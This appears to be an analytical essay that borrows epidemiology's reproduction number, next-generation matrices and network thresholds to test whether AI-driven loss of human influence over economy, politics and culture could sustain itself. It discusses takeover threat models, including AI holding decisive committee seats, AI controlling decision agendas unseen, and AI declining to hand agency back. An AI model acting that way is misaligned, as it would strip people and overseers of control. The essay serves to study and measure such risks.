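# The basic reproduction number as a test of whether human disempowerment sustains itself

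## Background: lost influence that causes further loss, and what a reproduction number counts

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures as artificial intelligence takes over more human work and judgement, without any single moment when a machine seizes power. Its proponents think that a loss of influence in one part of society helps to cause losses in others. Epidemiologists study a similar process, in which one infection leads to the next, and their standard measure of it is the basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of further infections that one infection causes before it ends, when almost everybody can still catch the disease. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. In principle, the same measure could be applied to lost influence, to test whether one loss causes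 on average more than one further loss before somebody reverses it.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Position*. They first circulated their argument in January 2025 and then published it at a machine-learning conference. They argue that large institutions have served people tolerably well so far for two reasons. People openly control them by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures have also needed human participation to run at all, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody was deliberately directing them. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, that need disappears. Firms and governments that keep humans in place anyway then lose out to those that don't.

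The lay summary of *Position* gives the example of a state that draws its revenue mainly from taxes on AI profits. The chain starts when AI systems take over paid work and tax revenue from wages falls. The government no longer depends on its citizens' labour for money, so it has less reason to give them representation. It can also use AI to influence their beliefs and behaviour, which makes it harder for them to organise against the change. The companies that gained from replacing workers spend some of their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy makes them richer still. The first economic loss therefore leads to political and cultural losses, which cause further economic loss.

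Oil states are a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that argues for taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a language model processes), compares a state funded by AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. It adds that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The comparison is better without that claim, because a government can pay its citizens well and still ignore what they want.

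The thesis is therefore about leverage, which is people's ability to make an economy, a state or a culture respond to what they want. A loss is a reduction in leverage in one of these domains, measured from a stated starting level, such as how closely a legislature followed its voters in a given year. The recovery rate is the share of an existing loss that people reverse per unit of time, whether through an election, a strike, a new law or taking up a task again. The average duration of a loss is the inverse of this rate, so if people reverse a quarter of existing losses each year, the average loss lasts four years.

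Critics have pressed hardest on recovery. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk and omit feedback that would hinder it, such as political mobilisation and conflict. In Jedlička's view, they therefore describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection is a little too strong, because the lay summary discusses whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that pressure in each domain weakens the means of resisting in the others. Both sides therefore agree that there is something like a recovery rate, but they disagree about how large it is and whether it falls as losses accumulate.

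Neither side estimates how much further loss a loss of influence causes. Kulveit and colleagues argue in words and give no threshold beyond which the process would sustain itself. Later accounts don't quantify it either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, describes an economy, a politics and a culture that end in "coupled degradation", but gives no rates. We can't tell from a list of mechanisms, however plausible, whether a loss fades or reproduces itself, because that depends on how much new loss each mechanism causes and how long the old loss lasts.

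### The simplest epidemic model

In the simplest model, each current infection gives rise to new infections at a rate b, and each ends at a rate g. An infection that ends at rate g lasts 1/g on average. It therefore causes b new infections per unit of time for 1/g units of time, which gives

R0 = b/g.

Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, points out that a very infectious disease can have a small R0 if people recover quickly, and a mildly infectious one can have a large R0 if people stay infectious for years. Seasonal influenza has an R0 not far above 1, while measles has an R0 of 12 to 18.

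For disempowerment, b is the rate at which one loss of leverage causes others, and g is the recovery rate. In an invented example, 100 small losses are scattered over a very large number of places where losses could occur, and people reverse a quarter of existing losses each year, so g = 0.25. If each loss causes 0.2 further losses a year, R0 is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. At 0.3 a year, R0 is 1.2. The original 100 losses are generation 0, the losses they cause directly are generation 1, and so on.

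| Generation | New losses, R0 = 0.8 | New losses, R0 = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 3 | 51 | 173 |
| 4 | 41 | 207 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |

A small increase in b, from 0.2 to 0.3, turns a process that dies out into one that keeps going. Even the process that dies out, shown in the left-hand column, does harm. Its generations add up to 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500, so the first 100 losses lead to 400 more before the chain ends.

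The same multiplier applies when new losses keep arriving from outside, as imported cases do in an epidemic. Better AI could cause such losses whether or not earlier losses contributed. Suppose outside pressure adds ten losses a year. With no reproduction, the number of losses at any one time would settle at 10/0.25 = 40. With b = 0.2, it would settle at 10/(0.25 − 0.2) = 200. If the outside pressure keeps rising, losses keep rising too, even if R0 never reaches one. An R0 below one therefore rules out a process that sustains itself, but still allows a great deal of disempowerment.

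### How the number changes as losses mount

R0 describes the beginning, when losses are rare. The effective reproduction number is the same count taken at any point in the process. In an epidemic it usually falls over time, because infectious people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. Brouwer writes it as R0 times the fraction of the population still susceptible. With an R0 of 1.2, it drops to one when a sixth of the population is no longer susceptible. Vaccinating that many people beforehand would have the same effect.

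In the classic version of the model, people who recover are immune. This fits lost influence badly, because a town that gets its newspaper back can lose it again. If recovered influence can be lost again, the share lost settles at 1 − 1/R0, where new losses balance recoveries. An R0 of 1.2 would keep about 17 per cent of leverage lost, and it would take an R0 of 10 to keep 90 per cent lost. So a process of loss can sustain itself and still stop far short of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

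But their argument also gives a reason for the effective number to rise. If losses of leverage weaken the courts, unions or elections through which people win leverage back, then g falls as losses mount. A case is subcritical when the reproduction number is below one and supercritical when it is above one. In the subcritical case above, b is 0.2 a year and losses last four years. If accumulated damage lengthens the average loss to six years, the effective number rises from 0.8 to 1.2, even though b stays the same. A measurement made while losses were rare would miss this increase.

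*The Failure of R0* points out that hardly anyone observes an epidemic when the first case arrives, so researchers have to calculate R0 indirectly, and their methods often disagree. Few of these methods yield the actual average number of secondary infections. The problem is probably worse for human influence, because epidemiologists agree on what an uninfected population is, but there is no agreed date before which people had not lost any influence.

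### Speed is a separate matter

R0 has no unit of time. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, write that the reproduction number estimated during an epidemic "encodes no temporal information". In the simple model, the growth rate is r = b − g, or g(R0 − 1). With b = 0.3 and g = 0.25 a year, R0 is 1.2 and losses grow at 5 per cent a year, doubling in about 14 years. If both rates were ten times larger, R0 would still be 1.2, but losses would double in less than a year and a half. A legislature might have time to respond only to the slower process.

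The two measures share a threshold, at R = 1 and r = 0. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed. Away from the threshold, calculating one from the other requires knowing the timing of transmission. Their example is HIV. They used tests of pregnant women in South Africa to estimate early growth of about 45 per cent a year. The R that this growth implies depends on how much transmission happens in the first months of infection. If most of it happens later, each person must infect more people in total to produce the same growth.

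The same ambiguity would affect anyone who tried to infer R0 from an index of declining human influence. Suppose losses grow at 5 per cent a year and earlier losses are the only cause. The simple model then gives an R0 of 1.2 if a loss lasts four years on average, and 2 if it lasts twenty. The result also depends on the choice of model. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses the formula R0 = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate, for the case in which the interval T between an infection and the ones it causes is always the same. That formula gives about 1.22 for four years and 2.72 for twenty.

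### Several kinds of loss: eigenvalues and loop gain

So far there has been one kind of loss. The thesis is about several, and an economic loss may cause a different number of political losses than a political loss causes economic ones. Brouwer explains how to get a single number out of this with a disease of adults and children. One infected adult infects on average 1.58 adults and 0.14 children. One infected child infects 0.84 adults and 1.72 children. (Epidemiologists set out these four numbers in a table, the next-generation matrix.)

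If two adults and one child are infected, the next generation contains four infected adults and two infected children, so the total doubles while the proportions stay the same. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a mix grows or shrinks when its proportions stay the same from one generation to the next, and here it is 2. Other starting mixes approach the same proportions over time. One infected adult and one infected child produce 4.28 infections in the next generation and 8.93 in the one after, so the growth factor is 2.14 and then 2.09, approaching 2. The largest eigenvalue is R0 because it is the average growth factor per generation once the starting mix no longer matters.

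This is also why it isn't enough to count how many further losses one loss causes. In another of Brouwer's examples, an infection of the second kind causes 0.4 infections of the first kind and 0.8 of its own, or 1.2 in all. An infection of the first kind causes 0.7 of its own kind and none of the second. Starting from 100 infections of the second kind, successive generations number 120, 124, 119 and 109, and they keep shrinking because the largest eigenvalue is 0.8, which is below 1. The total rises at first only because the second kind also causes infections of the first. Similarly, if economic losses damaged culture but cultural losses never affected the economy, the losses could look self-sustaining for several generations and then die out.

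What sustains a process that runs across several domains is a way back. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes one such circuit: a culture that no longer serves people distorts politics, politics distorts economic regulation, regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, and AI distorts culture further. Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance has grown or shrunk after one trip round a circuit like this, and it is the product of the links. Take a shorter circuit with invented numbers, in which a unit of economic loss causes 0.9 units of political loss, a unit of political loss causes 0.8 of cultural loss, and a unit of cultural loss causes 0.7 of economic loss. The loop gain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Each trip returns half of what set out, and the disturbance fades even though every link is real and every link makes things worse. Doubling the first link to 1.8 brings the gain to just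 over one. (Loop gain covers a whole trip and R0 a single generation, so the two numbers differ, but where there is only one loop they cross one together.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how failures could spread from one system to another, also concludes, without the arithmetic, that reinforcing effects may stay bounded and that analysts have to establish their direction and strength separately for each system.

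### Where evidence could come from

Four kinds of work bear on how strongly losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture cause one another. The mathematics is the most certain, but it only converts rates into a threshold, and the rates have to come from elsewhere. Models of reliance on AI add assumptions about how people behave. In one of them, *The enrichment paradox* (2026), simulated human capability falls most steeply once AI capability passes about 0.85 on a scale with a maximum near one, though that figure changes with the assumptions. Experiments on people can measure how quickly someone who relies on an AI system loses a skill and regains it. This is close to a direct measurement of recovery, but only for individuals and over short periods. None of this work has produced a published estimate of the strength of these effects. The fourth kind, data on institutions,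 comes closest to the right scale because it covers whole countries over decades. However, a common cause, such as steadily improving AI, could reduce leverage in all three domains at once even if no loss caused another.

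## The mathematics of coupled losses in the economy, politics and culture

To calculate a reproduction number for three domains at once, we have to define what counts as a loss in each, how it causes losses elsewhere and how people reverse it. The table gives one possible set of definitions. Leverage in each domain starts at 100 points on an agreed date.

| Domain | Loss | How it causes other losses | How people reverse it |
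|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need less human work, so a strike or a resignation costs them less | Governments collect less tax from wages and depend less on their citizens | Workers take tasks back, or win a share of what the machines produce |
| Politics | Policy follows voters less closely | Firms face weaker rules when they replace workers | Voters, courts or legislatures restore control |
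| Culture | What people read, watch and believe depends less on what people make and choose | Citizens find it harder to organise | Readers go back to human sources, or a town regains its newspaper |

### A formal measure of political loss

For politics, Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

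In a hypothetical committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If an AI system takes over one seat, only four of the ten consist entirely of people. With two AI seats the number falls to one, and with three it falls to zero, at which point the AI systems can outvote the people. If political leverage is the share of minimal coalitions that are all human, the three replacements lower it by 60, 30 and 10 percentage points. If it is the share of seats held by people, each replacement lowers it by 20 points.

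Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency. It can replace people in a decision, join the group that decides, or control which options people can choose from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls the third, agenda control, the most subtle, because people never learn about the options that the system left out. If AI controlled the agenda of a five-seat committee, people could still hold all five seats, and a count of votes would show no loss. A usable measure would therefore have to cover the agenda as well as the vote.

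The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Identifying human disempowerment requires knowing who is in that coalition as well, since a jury that has to be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, the whole jury.

A coalition count measures the size of a political loss, but we would also have to observe the economy and culture to find out how much loss follows there.

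### Comparing unlike losses

Economic and political losses have no obvious exchange rate, but the choice of units for each doesn't affect whether losses cross the threshold. Suppose that one point of economic loss causes 0.25 points of political loss over its lifetime, and that one point of political loss causes 0.25 points of economic loss. Measuring political loss in tenths of a point changes the first number to 2.5 and the second to 0.025, but their product is still 0.0625. The change of units cancels in the same way on every circuit, because a chain of losses that returns to its starting point leaves politics as many times as it enters.

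Let K be the next-generation matrix and D the diagonal matrix of conversion factors. In the new units, K becomes DKD⁻¹. If K multiplies some mix of losses w by λ, then DKD⁻¹ multiplies the converted mix Dw by the same λ. The eigenvalues, and therefore R0, stay the same.

A simple count of further losses depends on the units. If the loss of one economic point causes further losses of 0.4 economic points, 0.25 political points and 0.25 cultural points, the total is 0.9. If political losses are measured in tenths of a point instead, the total is 0.4 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 3.15. A different choice of units could give almost any total, which is one more reason to use the eigenvalue, since it does not depend on the units.

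The cancellation works only if the conversion rate is fixed. On the committee, the first seat was worth 60 points and the third was worth 10, so no single rate converts seats into coalitions. This matters less for R0, which describes small losses, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. The effective reproduction number later in the process can depend on the scale, and so can R0 if the measure doesn't respond to small losses at all.

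### From rates to the next-generation matrix

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz introduced the next-generation matrix in 1990. *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) popularised a standard way of calculating it. Modellers put the rates at which existing infections cause new ones in a matrix F, and the rates at which infections end or move from one stage to another in a matrix V.

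For lost influence, let x_E, x_P and x_C be the current losses in the economy, politics and culture. While they are small, the economic loss changes at the rate

f_EE x_E + f_EP x_P + f_EC x_C − g_E x_E.

Here f_EP is the amount of new economic loss that one point of political loss causes per year, and g_E is the recovery rate in the economy. Politics and culture have equations of the same form. Together they are

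x′ = (F − V)x,

where x′ is the change in x per year. If losses simply end, V has the three recovery rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and V⁻¹ contains the average durations. The next-generation matrix is

K = FV⁻¹.

The entry for economic loss caused by political loss is f_EP/g_P, the transmission rate times the average duration of a political loss. Each entry corresponds to b/g in the single-domain model, calculated for one pair of domains.

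V can also describe losses that move from one stage to another, such as from fresh to entrenched. Xue and Scoglio (2012), in *The network level reproduction number for infectious diseases*, explain that each entry of V⁻¹ is the average time that an infection starting in one stage spends in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people reverse fresh losses at a rate of 0.4 a year, while another 0.1 a year become entrenched because the staff who knew how to do the work have left. A loss then stays fresh for two years on average, and one in five becomes entrenched. If an entrenched loss lasts twenty years, the average loss lasts 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 years. If each loss causes 0.15 others a year, R0 is 0.9. If the two rates are instead 0.3 and 0.2, losses still stay fresh for two years, but two in five become entrenched, so the average loss lasts ten years and R0 rises to 1.5.

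Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover lost agency. AI systems in control would have to decide to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems that are part of many decision processes would be expensive. All three would make losses last longer. If some losses are permanent and keep causing new ones, the average duration is infinite, so V has no inverse and R0 is infinite.

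### Why the threshold is at one

*Mathematical epidemiology* (Brauer, 2017) gives the central result that the spectral radius of FV⁻¹ is below one exactly when all eigenvalues of F − V have negative real parts, in which case every small loss fades.

To see why, divide every entry of F by the same number s, and choose s so that losses neither grow nor shrink. Some mix of losses w then stays constant, with new losses exactly replacing those that end:

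(F/s)w = Vw.

Call the losses that end each year y, so that y = Vw. Then

Ky = FV⁻¹y = Fw = sVw = sy,

so s is an eigenvalue of K. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices without negative entries, a suitable mix exists and its eigenvalue is the largest, as long as each domain affects every other at least indirectly. So s is R0. In other words, R0 is the factor by which people would have to divide all transmission to bring the process to a standstill. If that factor is above one, losses were growing beforehand. If it is below one, they were already shrinking.

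Brauer lists conditions for this result. Existing infections may cause new ones but never prevent them. Recovery can only remove infections that exist, and moving between stages must not create any. No infections may arrive from outside, and the rest of the system must settle into a stable state when there is no infection.

The last condition fails for AI. If better AI keeps causing losses by itself, the state without losses isn't an equilibrium, so it can't be stable or unstable. But this outside pressure doesn't change F or V, which still determine whether losses level off or keep growing when the pressure is constant. The assumption of a stable background is also doubtful, because economies and political systems were changing before anybody used AI. And van den Driessche and Watmough's result is local, so it covers only small losses. In some models a large loss persists even though R0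 is below one, which epidemiologists call a backward bifurcation.

Each entry of K is an average over a whole domain, and it is easy to estimate it from an unrepresentative part. Early estimates of the R0 of SARS ranged from 2.2 to 3.6. According to Brauer, these values implied at least 30,000 cases in China in the first four months, but fewer than 800 were reported. The estimates came from hospitals and crowded apartment complexes, where the disease spread unusually well, and R0 in the whole population may have been between 1.2 and 1.6. A researcher who studied only the occupations that have adopted AI fastest could overestimate economic transmission in the same way.

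### An illustration with three domains

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that each domain reproduces 0.4 of its own losses, and that a loss in any domain causes 0.25 in each of the other two:

| New loss in | From one point of economic loss | From one point of political loss | From one point of cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Politics | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
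| Culture | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the three domains start with equal losses, each domain's loss in the next generation is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9 times as large, so R0 is 0.9. With cross-effects of 0.35 instead of 0.25, R0 is 1.1. Each domain's effect on itself is 0.4 in both cases, well below the 1 needed to sustain its losses alone, so the increase in R0 comes entirely from the stronger coupling.

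Where the losses begin makes little difference. In the second case, 100 points of purely economic loss cause 40 points of economic loss and 35 each of political and cultural loss. In the next generation, each domain loses about 40 more points. By then, an observer couldn't tell from the proportions alone that the losses began in the economy.

If losses last five years on average and R0 is 1.1, they grow by (1.1 − 1)/5, or 2 per cent, a year and double in about 35 years. If R0 is 0.9, they halve in about 35 years once the outside pressure stops.

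Before they fade, however, they cause many others. One outside loss causes K further losses directly, K² in the generation after that, and so on. The total, including the original loss, is

I + K + K² + K³ + … = (I − K)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. With an R0 of 0.9, one outside point of economic loss leads over time to about 4.1 points in the economy (counting the original), 2.9 in politics and 2.9 in culture. That adds up to ten points. Thieme (2025), in *Epidemic outbreaks in structured host populations*, proves for a broad class of epidemic models that the total effect can't exceed this sum when R0 is below one. The real effect is somewhat smaller, because somebody who is already infected can't be infected again. Tenfold is therefore a ceiling, which losses approach while they are small.

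Under continuing pressure, losses in the subcritical and supercritical cases stay similar for a long time. The next table shows the total loss in all three domains if AI adds one point of economic loss a year, starting from none.

| Years | No reproduction | R0 = 0.9 | R0 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 85.9 |

After ten years, the two cases with reproduction differ by two points out of 300. Probably no index of human influence could be precise enough to detect that difference. Yet one process will level off at 50 points, while the other will continue until losses are too large for the linear equations to apply. The difference between some reproduction and none shows up much sooner.

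Chance also matters if losses are separate events, such as the closure of a newspaper. Brauer explains that an outbreak with R0 above one can still die out early, because the first few infected people may infect nobody. If transmission is random and the duration of a loss varies at random around its average, the chance that one loss starts no lasting chain is 1/R0. At an R0 of 1.1, this is 91 per cent. For ten independent losses, the chance that all ten chains die out is 39 per cent, and it falls further with each new loss that outside pressure causes.

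### Intervening in one domain

Loop gain is easy to calculate for one circuit, but three domains that all affect one another contain many circuits. One way to handle them is to start with one loss in one domain and follow every chain it sets off until the chain returns to that domain. The total that returns is the type reproduction number. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* applies this idea to dogs and wild carnivores. Its type reproduction number is the number of dogs infected in the chain that one rabid dog starts, if the newly infected dogs infect no other animals. All the wildlife species can be grouped together, because only the number of infections that return to dogs matters for dog vaccination.

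*Structure of epidemic models* gives the formula for two groups:

T = k₁₁ + k₁₂k₂₁/(1 − k₂₂).

The first term is direct reproduction in group 1. The second term covers infections that pass to group 2 and return to group 1, and dividing by 1 − k₂₂ adds up all the generations of infection within group 2.

Now cut the illustration with an R0 of 1.1 at politics. One point of political loss directly causes 0.4 points of new political loss. It also causes 0.35 points each in the economy and culture, which reproduce their own and each other's losses. Together these two domains have a reproduction number of 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75, so each accumulates 0.35/(1 − 0.75) = 1.4 points. Each of those points causes 0.35 points of political loss. The total that comes back is

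0.4 + 2 × 1.4 × 0.35 = 1.38.

This is the loop gain at politics, with all the circuits included. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* states that an epidemic stops growing if more than 1 − 1/T of the target group is immune or isolated. Here, new political losses would have to fall by about 28 per cent to bring the gain down to one. Reversing political losses sooner, so that they lasted about 3.6 years instead of five, would have the same effect.

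van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, also covers target reproduction numbers, which extend the method to chosen entries of the matrix. In the same illustration, the threshold could be reached in several ways.

| What people reduce | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| All transmission | 9% |
| All effects between domains | 14% |
| All new losses in one domain | 28% |
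| Only the effect of economic losses on politics | 78% |

The last figure is so high because an economic loss can still affect politics through culture. For example, a law that stopped AI companies from funding election campaigns would not stop them from influencing politics through media they own.

Malaria is an encouraging precedent for working on one part of a loop. In the early twentieth century, Ronald Ross used a simple model to show that reducing the number of mosquitoes below a critical level was enough to eliminate the disease, and field trials supported this. According to Brauer, people had generally thought malaria would persist as long as there were mosquitoes.

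But an intervention in one domain can succeed only if the other domains wouldn't sustain their losses on their own. In the illustration, the economy and culture together have a reproduction number of 0.75. If their effects on each other were 0.65 instead of 0.35, that number would be 1.05, and even a complete end to political losses wouldn't stop the process.

*Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* points out that estimates from a single host are type reproduction numbers unless researchers have explicitly separated out transmission from the other host. Published estimates ranged from 1.01 to 4.9 for British cattle and from about 1.03 to 1.35 for badgers. If both numbers are above one but finite, and apply to the same area, neither animal can sustain the disease alone. Likewise, somebody who studied only politics in the illustration could find that each political loss led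 to 1.38 more and conclude that politics was undermining itself, even though only 0.4 of those losses arise within politics and the rest come back through the economy and culture.

### Delays and hidden losses

Two processes with the same reproduction number can differ greatly in how hard they are to control. Parag, in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* (2024), treats an epidemic as a feedback loop of the kind engineers study. Imported infections enter the loop, past infections produce new ones, and an intervention weakens some part of the loop.

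Parag replaces the reproduction number with two measures. The gain margin is the factor by which infections could be scaled before the process reaches the threshold. A margin of 2 means that a controlled epidemic stays under control unless infections double, and a margin of one half means that infections must be halved to bring the epidemic under control. The delay margin is how much longer an intervention could be delayed before control fails. If an intervention acts immediately and doesn't change the timing of infections, the gain margin is 1/R and R is sufficient. In the three-domain illustration with an R0 of 0.9, the gain margin is 1.11, so an 11 per cent increase in all transmission would bring the process to the threshold.

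Real interventions take time and change the timing of infections. In one of Parag's simulations, a control cuts infections to an eighth in an epidemic with an R of 4. This gives an effective number of 0.5, which suggests that infections could double safely. But the control also shortens the time between infections, much as isolating patients does. For one pattern of timing, this leaves a delay margin of only about 4.2 days, and a delay of 3.5 days causes large swings that bring the epidemic close to instability.

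*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that feedback control of a growing outbreak is feasible only if the total delay from infection to the effect of the response is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. The rule comes from one type of controller and has not been proved for every policy. Applied to the illustration with an R0 of 1.1, it would allow a delay of nearly eight years. If R0 were 1.5, with losses still lasting five years, it would allow about a year and a half, which is little time to notice a trend, agree on its cause and pass a law.

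Boudreaux suggests early signs that could shorten the first part of this delay: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decisions before the effects show up in an economy or a legislature.

People also cannot reverse losses they do not see. Parag finds that if people can act only on infections they have observed, they must observe at least 1 − 1/R of them to stop an epidemic, even when every intervention is immediate and perfect. This is 80 per cent when R is 5 but only 9 per cent when R is 1.1, so a process just above the threshold could be stopped even if most losses went unnoticed. That is reassuring about agenda control, provided that R0 is close to one and people almost completely reverse the losses they do see.

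Parag's margins require linear equations, a constant R and no randomness. Parlangeli, in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops* (2024), adds that they don't fit measures that turn on suddenly, such as lockdowns. The article also quotes the mathematician Alfio Quarteroni, who would welcome a test on a real epidemic. Parag's models with several types of infection leave out explicit interaction between the types, whereas the three-domain matrix is meant to represent interaction between domains. Parag expects the margins to remain valid if the models include such interaction.

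### Does R0 depend on the bookkeeping?

*The Failure of R0* objects that F, the rate of new infections, and V, the rate at which infections end, aren't unique. A modeller can add the same term to both, and the additions cancel, so the equations stay the same but R0 changes. R0 therefore depends on the modeller's judgement about what counts as a new infection. Van den Driessche and Watmough hold that only one choice is epidemiologically correct, which *The Failure of R0* disputes.

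The objection is stronger for influence than for disease, because it is often unclear whether a loss is new. Suppose that people reverse losses at a rate of 0.5 a year, but half of these reversals soon fail. Each loss also causes 0.3 others a year. One researcher leaves out the failed reversals and calculates a reproduction number of 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Another counts each failed reversal as a recovery followed by a new loss, and calculates (0.3 + 0.25)/0.5 = 1.1.

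The two researchers still agree that losses grow by 5 per cent a year and that the process is above the threshold. They also agree on the remedy, which is to prevent 0.05 new losses a year for each existing one. The first describes this as a cut of a sixth, from 0.3 to 0.25, and the second as a cut of an eleventh, from 0.55 to 0.5. The objection therefore doesn't affect the test of whether losses sustain themselves, but it does mean that an R0 of 1.2 from one study isn't necessarily worse than an R0 of 1.1 from another.

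*The Failure of R0* raises a related problem with diseases that pass through several hosts. If one person infects two mosquitoes and each mosquito infects three people, one human case leads to six others. The next-generation matrix gives √6, or about 2.4, because it counts the step from person to mosquito as a generation. Likewise, if a circuit through three domains has a loop gain of 0.5, its R0 is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.8. The loop gain better shows how much of a loss returns to the domain where it began.

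### Backlash

Jedlička's complaint that the disempowerment thesis leaves out mobilisation and conflict is harder to answer, because it affects the theorem. If people who lose their jobs organise and win political influence, an economic loss reduces political loss. The corresponding entry of F is then negative, which violates the theorem's condition that losses never prevent other losses. As a result, the largest eigenvalue of K may not be real, and its size may no longer mark the threshold.

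The Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which small losses change one another, can still be used to test stability. Here it is F − V with the negative entries kept. Small losses fade if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

In an example with invented numbers, the economy and politics each reproduce 0.8 of their own losses. Each point of political loss also adds 0.5 points of economic loss, while each point of economic loss reduces political loss by 0.4 points. The rows of K are therefore (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0.8), and its eigenvalues are 0.8 ± 0.45i. If both domains recover at the rate g, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are g(−0.2 ± 0.45i). The real parts are negative, so losses fade. If each loss lasts five years, the level of loss in each domain swings up and down over a period of about 70 years, and the swings shrink by 4 per cent a year. In some phases people have more political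 leverage than at the start.

If −0.4 is changed to +0.4, so that unemployed people lose political influence instead of gaining it, R0 is about 1.25 and losses grow by about 5 per cent a year. The entries are the same size in both cases, so a researcher who measured how strongly economic losses affect politics, but got the direction wrong, would reach the opposite conclusion about whether disempowerment sustains itself.

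With backlash, whether losses fade can depend on their timing, which isn't true when all the entries are positive. Suppose the two cross-effects are stronger, so the rows are (0.8, 0.9) and (−0.9, 0.8). The eigenvalues are 0.8 ± 0.9i, and their size is 1.2. If the durations of losses vary at random around the same average, as in the equations above, losses still fade because the real part, 0.8, is below one. But if every loss has its effects after the same fixed interval, the size matters instead, and the swings grow by a fifth in each generation. People respond to a loss that is already being reversed, then relax while the next one builds up.

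People may put up with small losses, or fail to notice them, and organise a backlash only once losses are large. The negative entry is then zero near the no-loss state, so R0 doesn't include the backlash. A society could therefore have an R0 above one and still stop its losses at a moderate level, if people had enough leverage left when they decided to organise.

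## Networks of institutions and the largest adjacency eigenvalue

The three-domain matrix treats the economy, politics and culture as single units, but people lose leverage over particular firms, agencies, newspapers and communities, which influence one another unevenly. A regulator may depend on three companies for advice, while one software supplier serves thousands of customers. The network version of the reproduction number depends on which institutions are connected, as well as on the rates of transmission and recovery.

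### From ties to a threshold

In the simplest network model, people either have their usual leverage over an organisation or have lost it. Once they have lost it, the organisation passes the loss along each of its ties at rate β. People win leverage back at the recovery rate g, and can then lose it again. A tie might connect a ministry with the company that writes its software, or a newspaper with the agency that supplies its stories. For now, suppose influence is equally strong in both directions.

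The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two organisations share a tie and a 0 where they don't. If p_i is the probability that organisation i is in the lost state, then

p_i′ = β(1 − p_i) Σ_j a_ij p_j − g p_i.

The first term is the rate of new losses. It is the chance that people still have leverage over organisation i, multiplied by the pressure from neighbours where they have lost it. The second term is recovery. While losses are rare, 1 − p_i is close to one and the equations become

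p′ = (βA − gI)p.

A pattern of losses that is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ therefore grows at the rate βλ − g. The fastest-growing pattern belongs to the largest eigenvalue, λ1, and even that one shrinks if

β/g < 1/λ1.

In terms of the next-generation matrix, K is (β/g)A, so R0 is λ1β/g.

Wang and colleagues proposed this threshold in 2003 for computer viruses. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* and tested the threshold on real networks. One consisted of 11,461 parts of the internet with 32,730 links between them. Each part has 5.7 links on average, and the average alone would put the threshold at 1/5.7, or about 0.18. The largest eigenvalue is 75.2, which puts the threshold at 1/75.2, or about 0.013. In simulations, infections began to persist at about the lower figure. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026)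 still defines a network's epidemic threshold as 1/λ1.

The threshold exists only because organisations can return to their original state. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) models communities in which dissatisfied users of one technology can switch to a rival but never go back to using none. The share of people who have adopted nothing can then only fall, so even a small amount of adoption never dies out, however slowly it spreads. This matters for measuring recovery because a hospital that replaces one AI supplier with another may get better service, but its staff haven't regained the ability to work without AI.

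### One hundred organisations and a supplier

Suppose 100 organisations have four ties each, all within the group. If each has the same chance x of being in the lost state, each receives pressure from four neighbours, so λx = 4x and λ1 = 4. The threshold is 1/λ1 = 0.25.

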